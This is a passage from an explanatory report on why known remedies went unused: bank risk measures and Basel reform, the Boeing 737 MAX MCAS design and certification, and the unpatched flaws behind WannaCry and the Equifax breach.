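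UBS's *Annual Report 2008* gives a net loss of 20.9 billion Swiss francs for the year, mostly from fixed income trading. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* quotes the bank as saying that its balance sheet had been too large and its risk controls had failed. The bank also blamed its emphasis on growth and its pay practices. People who wanted the bank to expand could cite its low value-at-risk, but that was not the only reason it expanded.

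### Whether anyone had a remedy

Taleb had identified a weakness, but that did not amount to a known fix. Expected shortfall was much closer to being one, though it has two problems of its own.

Expected shortfall is harder to back-test than value-at-risk. For value-at-risk, a supervisor only has to count the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. Expected shortfall is an average of the worst losses, and at 97.5 per cent a year provides only about six of them, so one extreme day can dominate the result. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved that no scoring rule can rank forecasts of expected shortfall alone by accuracy, as scoring rules can for quantiles such as value-at-risk. Some people took this to mean that expected shortfall could not be back-tested, but Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely showed in 2014 that workable tests exist. Before the crisis, though, a regulator could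 reasonably have seen the difficulty of back-testing as a reason to hesitate over adopting expected shortfall.

The second, more serious problem is that expected shortfall comes from the same data as value-at-risk, so on calm data it would also have been low. If losses follow a normal distribution, value-at-risk at 99 per cent is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent is 2.34. If extreme losses are much more common, as in a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is only about 7 per cent higher than value-at-risk. If markets then become three times as volatile as in the data, both forecasts are too low by a factor of three. In the bond example, a bank that estimated the risk from a year without defaults would get zero from either measure. The positions that UBS had entered as riskless would also have had an expected shortfall of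 zero.

The data mattered more than the formula, and regulators could have partly addressed this. The 1996 rules required banks to run stress tests but attached no capital charge to the results. Regulators could have based part of the charge on 1998 prices without any new mathematics. This would have helped somewhat, although the securities that did the most damage in 2007 barely existed in 1998, and no modern record contained a nationwide fall in American house prices.

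The Basel Committee had also begun to close one gap before the crisis. In November 2005 it revised its *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) to require extra capital for the risk of default in banks' trading holdings, and many banks had until 2010 to comply. After the crisis the committee judged that most of the trading losses had come from falling prices and downgrades, with few defaults, so adopting the revision faster would not have addressed the main source of the losses.

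The best candidate for a fix is probably a limit on leverage, which caps a bank's total assets relative to its capital without using any model of risk. American regulators already applied one to commercial banks, and Switzerland imposed one on UBS and Credit Suisse in late 2008. Such a limit was not reliable protection, since American banks subject to one also needed rescuing, partly because they had moved assets into separate vehicles that did not count toward it. A limit would have reduced the balance sheet that UBS itself called excessive and made the bank's losses easier to absorb, but it would not have stopped UBS from buying mortgage securities.

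By the tests used for the other disasters, the people in charge knew of the weakness and a better measure was available, but that measure would not have prevented the losses. The obstacle was partly institutional, because banks preferred a rule that let them hold less capital and no regulator wanted to be the first to require more in a profitable decade. It was also partly that nobody had a tested way to measure risks absent from the historical record.

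### From stressed value-at-risk to expected shortfall

The crisis quickly changed the debate. Wood reported in *Basel II backlash* that critics who had complained about technical details were now attacking the foundations of the rules. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a second charge based on stressed value-at-risk, which a bank calculates by applying a year of crisis prices, such as those of 2007 and 2008, to its present portfolio. The total capital charge is the sum of the ordinary and stressed charges. If the stressed figure is twice the current one, the total charge triples, to about $285 million for the bank with a $95 million charge.

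Stressed value-at-risk addressed the reliance on data from calm periods, which had been the larger problem. But it is still a quantile, so it has the defect shown in the bond example, and it covers only dangers that resemble a past crisis.

In May 2012 the committee proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall, as part of its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (the assets a bank holds for trading). It published the new standard in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. Banks with approved models must now calculate expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent, using data from a period of stress, and assume that hard-to-sell assets take up to 120 days to sell instead of ten. The committee kept value-at-risk for back-testing, because counting exceptions was simpler. It also added an attribution test, which compares the profits and losses from a trading desk's risk model with those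 from the bank's pricing systems. A desk that fails badly loses permission to use its model.

### Where the reform stood in December 2026

The committee originally asked countries to apply the trading-book standard from 2019. In December 2017 it postponed this to January 2022, the date for the rest of its post-crisis reforms, known as Basel III, and it later allowed another year because of the pandemic. A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026) reports that by May 2025 about 70 per cent of the committee's members had put the wider package into force or were about to. Three of the largest financial markets had not finished the part on trading.

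| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Rules due from 1 January 2027, with temporary relief planned to the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Fixed-formula rules from 1 January 2027; internal models with expected shortfall from 1 January 2028 |
| United States | Proposed in March 2026; Federal Reserve vote expected in December; no compliance date in the proposal |

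The European Commission had already used the two years of postponement that EU law allowed when it adopted a further act on 4 June 2026. According to *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026), the act includes a multiplier to offset the effect on banks whose capital requirements would rise. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* calls the act a three-year delay, and for a bank whose extra requirement the multiplier cancels, the effect is nearly the same. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to object. The Commission is also preparing permanent changes, and dealers want those changes to recognise that losses in different markets partly offset each other, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026).

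Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) split the rules into two parts, with a later date for models. Its policy director, Bailey, explained in *Basel 3.1* that consistency between the largest markets is valuable because trading is so international, and that the later date left time to see what others did. In June 2026 the PRA also proposed to monitor the results of the attribution test for three years instead of one before they affect a bank's capital.

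American regulators first proposed their version in July 2023. The whole package would have required large banks to hold about 20 per cent more capital, and the banks persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press for changes. The March 2026 proposal would instead reduce the banks' capital by about 4.8 per cent (Schroeder, *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent*). Michael Barr, who led the 2023 attempt and still sits on the Federal Reserve's board, opposed the new version because he thought it would increase the risk to the financial system. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the proposal still includes the switch to expected shortfall. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Without a deadline,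 banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money to prepare (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

The United States took eight months to turn the 1996 Basel amendment into a final rule. The 2016 standard will be twelve years old when Britain applies its rules on banks' own models in 2028. One likely reason for the slower adoption is that the 1996 amendment offered banks lower capital charges if they used their own models, whereas the 2016 standard could raise them. Each jurisdiction also has a reason to wait, because applying a stricter rule first puts its own banks at a disadvantage. Europe has cited American and British delays, and Britain has cited the need to stay in line with other markets. These delays can continue even if everyone agrees that expected shortfall is the better measure.

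Once the new rules apply, few banks may end up using expected shortfall models. They can instead choose a standardised approach, in which regulators supply the formula and the weights. It usually requires more capital but avoids the cost of building models and passing the tests. Wilkes reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (2026) that even the latest changes should only slightly increase the number of desks that use models. Bautzer found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (2026) that Europe's temporary relief had also done little to encourage the use of models. Wood reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (2026) that UBS and the Bank of Montreal, which are already subject to the new regime, both chose the standardised approach. In 1997 Taleb wanted regulators to stop relying on banks' value-at-risk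 models, and many banks are now giving up their own models, largely because they cost too much to keep.

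## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2012 to 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to sell, but, like bank regulators who let banks measure their own risks, it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this arrangement on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and on 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died. On both flights a faulty sensor led software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

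The fullest account of how this happened is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it agrees on the main technical points with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

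### Larger engines and a new use for the tail

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. The 737 dated from 1967 and sat low. The previous version's engines were only 17 inches off the ground, so engineers mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

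This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. With the engines in their new position, a nose that was already high tended to rise further. In a wind-up turn, a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires in flight tests, pilots also felt the control column go slack, although the rules call for a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, and it then turned to software.

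MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged flap along the stabiliser's rear edge. They tilt the stabiliser itself to trim the aircraft, so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing. When the angle-of-attack reading was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevator, so if it tilts far enough, pulling on the column can no longer raise the nose.

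The first version of MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The g-force is not high in a slow stall, so Boeing dropped that condition, which had been the only independent check on the angle-of-attack reading. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up while the reading stayed high, MCAS paused for five seconds and then pushed the nose down again. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the column became too heavy to move.

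The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS read only one at a time, switching sides from one flight to the next. These sensors stick out into the airflow, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. Press analyses of federal data, which the House committee cites, found at least 140 cases of such damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s. Some sensors in a large fleet were certain to fail, so safety depended on how the pilots responded.

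### The flights on which MCAS misfired

MCAS misfired on three flights. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to the Lion Air aircraft. Indonesia's accident report, published a year later, concluded that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop in Florida had set it wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They flew on safely, but the captain did not mention the stabiliser or the switches in the maintenance log.

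The next morning's crew countered more than 20 activations and never used the switches. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including the design's reliance on one sensor, the lack of information for pilots, the repair shop's mistake, and how the crew and the airline handled the aircraft.

The Ethiopian pilots did use the switches, as the FAA had told crews to do after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand, so they restored the power and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed MCAS and traced the bad sensor reading to an electrical fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and objected that the report said too little about the crew's failure to control their speed. Either way, the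 left sensor was wrong by about 60 degrees and the right sensor was working.

### The pressure to avoid simulator training

Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive retraining. The FAA ranks the training that pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which can be as little as reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing aimed for Level B, which allows lectures or computer lessons. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

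The House Transportation Committee found that this training goal affected how Boeing described MCAS. In May 2013 the programme's chief engineer, Michael Teal, listed the goal among 14 open risks and cited MCAS as one reason for concern. Weeks later, a group of Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to call it MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing feature that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA approved the plan.

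On 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He wrote that MCAS activated only far outside normal flight. Boeing's leaders had approved the more powerful version hours earlier. The FAA official who agreed to the request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. Almost no airline pilots knew MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash.

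Boeing replies that it never hid the system. It had named MCAS to regulators and airlines many times and called it new, and FAA staff saw the expanded version during flight tests. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the system but objects that the company deliberately chose its wording to limit scrutiny. The 2013 meeting notes support that objection, although senior managers did not attend.

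The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, so a manager who expected a crash would have chosen training just to save money. Boeing's decision against training therefore does not prove that it knowingly traded lives for sales. The large penalty for failure had little effect on people who did not expect to fail, as with Thiokol's contract for the shuttle boosters.

### Certification by Boeing's own staff

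By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft. Boeing paid the employees who did this work, called authorised representatives, but they owed a duty to the FAA. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement with AI companies' assessments of their own systems.

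The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. Boeing did not update some certification documents to describe the expanded version of MCAS. The review concluded that with full information, the FAA would probably have opened a formal inquiry, called an "issue paper", into the new use of the stabiliser and seen that it could overpower the elevator. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers about the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. The review also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its own representatives (Insurance Journal, 2019).

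The Transportation Department's Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in June 2020. Boeing had presented the software as a change to an existing system that would rarely act, so the FAA's engineers did not examine it closely. In February 2021, the Inspector General wrote in a second report that FAA guidance did not adequately deal with adding new technology to an old design.

The FAA might not have caught the fault even if it had delegated none of the work. On another MAX problem, the risk that debris from a broken engine could cut the rudder cable, FAA managers accepted Boeing's position although at least 18 of their staff recommended against it. The international reviewers did not oppose delegation in general and worried more about poor communication. In February 2019 the FAA drafted its own review of how it had certified MCAS, but never finished it. The draft found gaps in what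 Boeing had sent but no breach of the rules. So the rules themselves allowed much of what went wrong. Under them, the FAA judged changes to an old design largely one by one, and Boeing did not have to report every worrying test result.

### Comparing two sensors

The simplest remedy was for MCAS to read both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. Boeing had already built something similar for the KC-46, the Air Force refuelling tanker on which it first used MCAS. That version read at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing cited the tanker's record to regulators as evidence for the MAX, although the two versions differed in these respects. The MAX case therefore easily passes the remedy test.

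The knowledge test gives a less clear result. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer, who was also an authorised representative, asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor or whether something checked the reading. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim, another engineer asked what would happen if the reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided that no redesign was needed, because other systems would react to the failure and MCAS's effect was small in comparison. Teal told the committee that when he approved the design he did not know that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

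Comparing the sensors would very probably have prevented both crashes, because on each flight one sensor was right and the other was far off. The pilots would still have faced false stall warnings and conflicting speed readings, but the crew that flew to Jakarta on 28 October kept control of the aircraft for the rest of a 90-minute flight after stopping the stabiliser.

FAA guidance says that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, but Boeing's safety rating for a false activation was too low to require a second sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false activation like a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already trained for, and respond within about four seconds. FAA guidance supported that assumption, though the international reviewers found no studies behind it. The NTSB found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would react when a bad sensor also set off several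 other alarms at once.

Boeing had evidence that four seconds was optimistic. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot took more than ten seconds to stop the stabiliser from moving on its own and rated the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked at the time whether the whole system should carry that rating, since not every pilot would react quickly enough. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but never sent it to the FAA, which did not require Boeing to do so.

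Some of this was honest error. The engineers discussed the danger, gave reasons for dismissing it, and relied on the regulator's own figure for reaction time. But they could have checked the assumption with an afternoon in a simulator, and the company had reasons not to look harder. A system that turns itself off has to warn the pilots, who then need to be taught about it. Boeing sketched an MCAS warning light in 2012 but dropped it, later explaining that an existing light for the speed trim system covered the same failure. It is reasonable to infer, though not proven, that the goal of limiting pilot training made a second sensor less attractive.

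### The alert that did not work

Boeing meant every MAX to display an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. By mistake, the supplier's software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which more than 80 per cent of the fleet did not have. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the error.

Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. In September an authorised representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned new software for a larger model, the MAX 10. Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but did not send it, and did not tell the FAA about the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

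The alert passes the first two tests because it already worked on aircraft that had the gauge and Boeing knew how to extend it to the rest. It is also the clearest example of an institutional obstacle. Nobody doubted that the alert was broken, and a software repair would have been cheap, but Boeing kept to its own update schedule, reasoning that pilots could fly safely without the message.

The alert mostly fails the counterfactual test. It would have shown pilots that the sensors disagreed, but it would not have stopped MCAS or told them what to do. It might have saved flight 610 indirectly. If the message had appeared on 28 October, the captain would probably have reported it, and mechanics would have had a reason to check the new sensor. For this reason, the Indonesian investigators counted the alert's absence as a contributing factor. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known faults before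 take-off and its pilots had six minutes, so one more message would hardly have helped them.

### Synthetic airspeed

The third remedy, synthetic airspeed, would have required the most work. The system estimates an aircraft's speed from several kinds of data and compares the estimate with the instrument readings. It can also detect a faulty angle-of-attack sensor and stop other systems from using that sensor. Boeing had fitted a version to the 787, which entered service in 2011.

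Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint after the second crash. He said that engineers had proposed synthetic airspeed for the MAX and that managers had rejected it because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. He was recalling an argument he had lost, but the training goal his account relies on is well documented.

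Synthetic airspeed had been verified on the 787, which has far more modern electronics, but nobody had shown that it would work on a 737. Ewbank wrote that nobody could be certain it would have prevented the crashes. A version that blocked bad readings from reaching MCAS would have prevented them, but one that only corrected the speed display would not have. Cost is also a fairer objection to synthetic airspeed than to comparing two existing sensors. A well-run company might have rejected synthetic airspeed and still built a safe aircraft, so this case is weaker evidence of institutional failure than the other two.

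### The 132 days between the crashes

Boeing issued a bulletin to airlines on 6 November 2018 about false angle-of-attack readings, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to use the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing first described MCAS to all its operators on 10 November, after airlines had asked for more information. On 27 November a Boeing vice-president told pilots at American Airlines that a software update might take about six weeks.

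On 3 December FAA engineers, using the agency's standard method for aircraft already in service, estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying, because it thought the directive reduced the danger enough while Boeing rewrote the software. The House committee made the estimate public only a year later.

Boeing was still defending the design. It told the FAA on 17 December that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated false activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one. On 30 January 2019 it wrote that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals remained valid. It had submitted new software on 21 January, but long technical discussions with the FAA and a 35-day government shutdown delayed the update. By March the FAA expected to order the change in April.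 The Ethiopian aircraft crashed on 10 March, 132 days after the Lion Air crash and 48 days after Boeing submitted the update.

The FAA's estimate assumed 15 accidents in a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 to 45 years, or an average of one every two to three years. The actual interval between the two crashes was 132 days, between one-eighth and one-fifth of that. If accidents occurred at random at the average rate, the chance of one within 132 days would be between 11 and 17 per cent, which is low but not astonishingly so.

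That comparison makes the estimate look more accurate than it was, because the fleet was still small. Between the crashes it averaged roughly 300 aircraft, a sixteenth of 4,800. At the same risk per aircraft, a fleet of that size would have one fatal accident every 32 to 48 years, and the chance of one within 132 days was about 1 in 100. Letting the aircraft fly for a few months therefore looked reasonable by the FAA's figures.

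A cruder method, projecting the fleet's crash rate forward, would have given a much higher estimate. The MAX fleet had flown roughly 150 aircraft-years when flight 610 crashed, and it flew about 108 more before the second crash. At one crash per 150 aircraft-years, 0.7 crashes would be expected in that period, about 70 times as many as the FAA's estimate implies. A rate based on a single crash is very uncertain, and warning the pilots should have lowered it somewhat. But the FAA had another reason to doubt its figure, because MCAS had misfired on two flights before it made the estimate. One crew had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help, so there was little basis for assuming that nearly every crew would cope.

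Other countries grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA was the last major authority to do so, on 13 March. It could have grounded the plane in November until the new software was ready, which would have been expensive but required no new knowledge.

### The final fix and the return to service

The update that Boeing had expected to take weeks took until November 2020. In June 2019 FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight control computer could also make the stabiliser run away. Boeing then redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two computers checked each other, and regulators examined much of the rest of the system. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. European regulators followed in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flights in January 2023.

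| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX, 2017 to 2019 | 737 MAX since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two; MCAS turns off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Activations | Once | Repeatedly, while the reading stays high | Once for each time the angle becomes too high |
| How pilots overcome it | Pull back on the column | Flip the cutout switches in time | Pull back on the column |

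The FAA also required a working disagreement alert on every aircraft, wiring changes, and simulator training for every MAX pilot. Boeing had recommended simulator training in January 2020, after trying to avoid it since the start of the programme. The new MCAS restored the main safeguards of the tanker's version, which supports the view that a sound design was available before the MAX flew. Comparing sensors would not have made the stabiliser system completely safe, because of the extra fault in the flight control computer.

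### Crew alerting and the retrofits

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It also addressed the confusion pilots faced in the two crashes. Most modern airliners have a central crew-alerting system that ranks warnings and directs pilots to the most urgent one. The 737 never had one, and the FAA had allowed the MAX an exception. The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without such a system after 27 December 2022.

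Boeing had not finished certifying the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by that date. It argued that pilots would be safer if every 737 had the same cockpit, and Congress lifted the deadline for those two models days before it took effect. In return, Congress required that the whole MAX fleet be given a third, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. The calculated source closely resembles the kind of check that engineers had wanted from synthetic airspeed.

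Airlines must retrofit MAX aircraft already in service within three years of the FAA's certification of the MAX 10, which Boeing first planned to deliver in 2020. At the start of 2026, Boeing was still working on the certification and expected to complete it that year. Until an airline makes the changes, its aircraft can fly with the two-sensor version from 2020.

### The legal aftermath

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's pilot-training specialists about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of the money, about $1.8 billion, went to airlines, and $500 million went to the victims' families. Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that engineers had not told him about the redesign. A Texas jury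 acquitted him in March 2022.

The agreement was two days from expiring when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its promises on compliance, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion, including $445 million more for the families. O'Connor disagreed with the government that dismissing the case served the public interest, but he dismissed it in November 2025 because he thought the law gave him little power to refuse. Relatives of the victims asked an appeals court to revive it.

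Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in the families' civil lawsuits in 2021, which left only the amount of compensation in dispute. It has settled most of these cases. In the first to reach a verdict, a Chicago jury in November 2025 awarded $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant who died on flight 302.

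## Software patches released but not installed, 2017 to 2026

Most computer owners can decide when to install a software fix, whereas U.S. airlines had to install Boeing's repaired software before they could carry passengers in a 737 MAX again. In 2017, two of the most damaging computer attacks on record used flaws that the software's makers had fixed about two months earlier.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner did not intend, such as read private files. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Publishing a patch also tells attackers that the flaw exists and roughly where it is, so anyone who has not installed the patch is in more danger than before. People who find a flaw therefore usually report it privately and hold back the details for a while. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report by an AI company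 that now searches for such flaws, describes the usual convention as publishing the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

### WannaCry and the National Health Service

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. A month later an anonymous group published an attack tool for it, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry began spreading through the flaw, locking computers and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries.

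The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, covers WannaCry's effect on England's National Health Service (NHS). The attack locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, many because they had switched off their own systems as a precaution. The NHS estimated that it cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to divert emergency patients. The disruption would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the program from locking more machines on the evening of the attack.

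Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. Only about 5 per cent of the NHS's equipment still ran Windows XP, the old system that Microsoft no longer patched and that much of the early commentary blamed. Old equipment was a harder problem where XP was built into machines such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves and manufacturers often supported poorly. Hospitals could still have disconnected these machines from the rest of the network, at some inconvenience.

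NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, had emailed trusts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install the patch. It could not compel them to, and the Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether they had installed it. NHS Digital had also inspected the security of 88 trusts, and all of them failed. On the afternoon of the attack, NHS England, which led the emergency response, asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch, a request that could have been sent at any time in the previous eight weeks.

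Either the patch or properly managed firewalls would have protected the Windows 7 machines, and the trusts had no strong reason to refuse either. NHS Digital thought the trusts had misunderstood the risk and overestimated their readiness. The auditors found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, although inspectors' leadership ratings had not covered computer security. Infected trusts tended to be larger, and some trusts said mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain.

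### Equifax and the missing recipient

Equifax keeps credit records on most American adults. Its website for disputing errors in those records used Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. The makers of Struts announced a serious flaw and released a fix on 7 March 2017. On 13 May, 67 days later, attackers began copying personal data through the unpatched website. They continued for about 76 days and took information on about 148 million Americans.

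Equifax's policy was to install critical patches within 48 hours, and its security staff sent a warning with that deadline to more than 400 people, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018). The Government Accountability Office's *Data Protection* (2018) reports that the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for patching the website never received the warning. Equifax scanned its network a week after the flaw was announced, but the scan did not detect the flaw on that website.

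A complete inventory of its computer systems would have made both of Equifax's mistakes less likely. A 2015 internal audit had found that the company had no such inventory. Equifax never carried out another audit and did not fix several of the problems the 2015 audit had found, according to *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations rips into Equifax* (2019). Nobody was clearly responsible for checking that the patches required by policy had been installed. *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises the findings of the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, describes a gap between the people who wrote security policy and the people who ran the systems.

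An expired certificate then hid the theft. Equifax had a device that inspected traffic leaving its network, but it could not read encrypted traffic without a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential that has to be renewed. According to GAO, the certificate had lapsed about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee gives 19 months. More than 300 other certificates had expired. When an administrator replaced the device's certificate on 29 July, signs of the intrusion appeared almost at once, and Equifax took the website offline the next day.

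Attackers acted sooner than the figure of 67 days suggests. Unidentified intruders scanned Equifax's systems on 10 March, three days after the announcement, and soon afterwards got into the website and confirmed that they could run commands. They took nothing, and Equifax treats the theft in May as a separate incident. Installing the patch within the 48-hour deadline would very probably have prevented the theft, but it might not have kept the first intruders out.

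Equifax is one of the clearest cases of a verified fix going unused. The patch was free, and nobody in the company argued against installing it. Its managers had a strong financial reason to want it installed, since the breach led to a 2019 settlement of at least $575 million. As at General Motors, the company had the information, but it did not reach the person who could have acted on it.

### How long organisations take to patch

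The two attacks led to a great deal of advice about patching faster, but organisations have recently become slower, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to have been used in attacks, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, as CyberScoop reports. The median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, so the typical delay for all listed flaws would be longer.

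These figures predate the recent rise in AI-assisted searches for flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out, so AI does not explain the decline. Part of the explanation is that there are more listed flaws to fix. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders who work harder every year and still fall behind. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied more than a billion repair records for the analysis. Qualys sells tools for this problem, but its collection of records is among the largest available.

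Leaving most flaws unpatched for a time can be sensible, because attackers never use most of them. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence that attackers had used only 5.5 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, since some attacks go undetected.

Suppose a company has 1,000 unpatched flaws, of which attackers will eventually use about 55, and it can fix 100 a month. If it fixes flaws in random order, it will fix five or six of the dangerous ones in the first month. If it could tell which ones were dangerous, it would fix all 55 in less than three weeks. So a company that leaves most of its flaws unpatched may still be well run if it fixes the dangerous ones first.

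This defence doesn't apply to WannaCry, Equifax or most of the delays in Verizon's data. The Windows and Struts flaws both came with urgent official warnings, and CISA's list contains only flaws that attackers have already used. A listed flaw may still be harmless to a particular organisation, such as when the affected program runs on a machine that outsiders cannot reach, but such cases are unlikely to explain most of the 74 per cent.

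### The cost of a bad update

The other reason to wait is that a patch can break something. A stricter check on incoming data may reject data the system used to accept, and updating one component can force changes to several others. Testing takes two to six weeks for an ordinary software package and longer for regulated or embedded equipment, according to an analysis by the security vendor Tuskira in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026).

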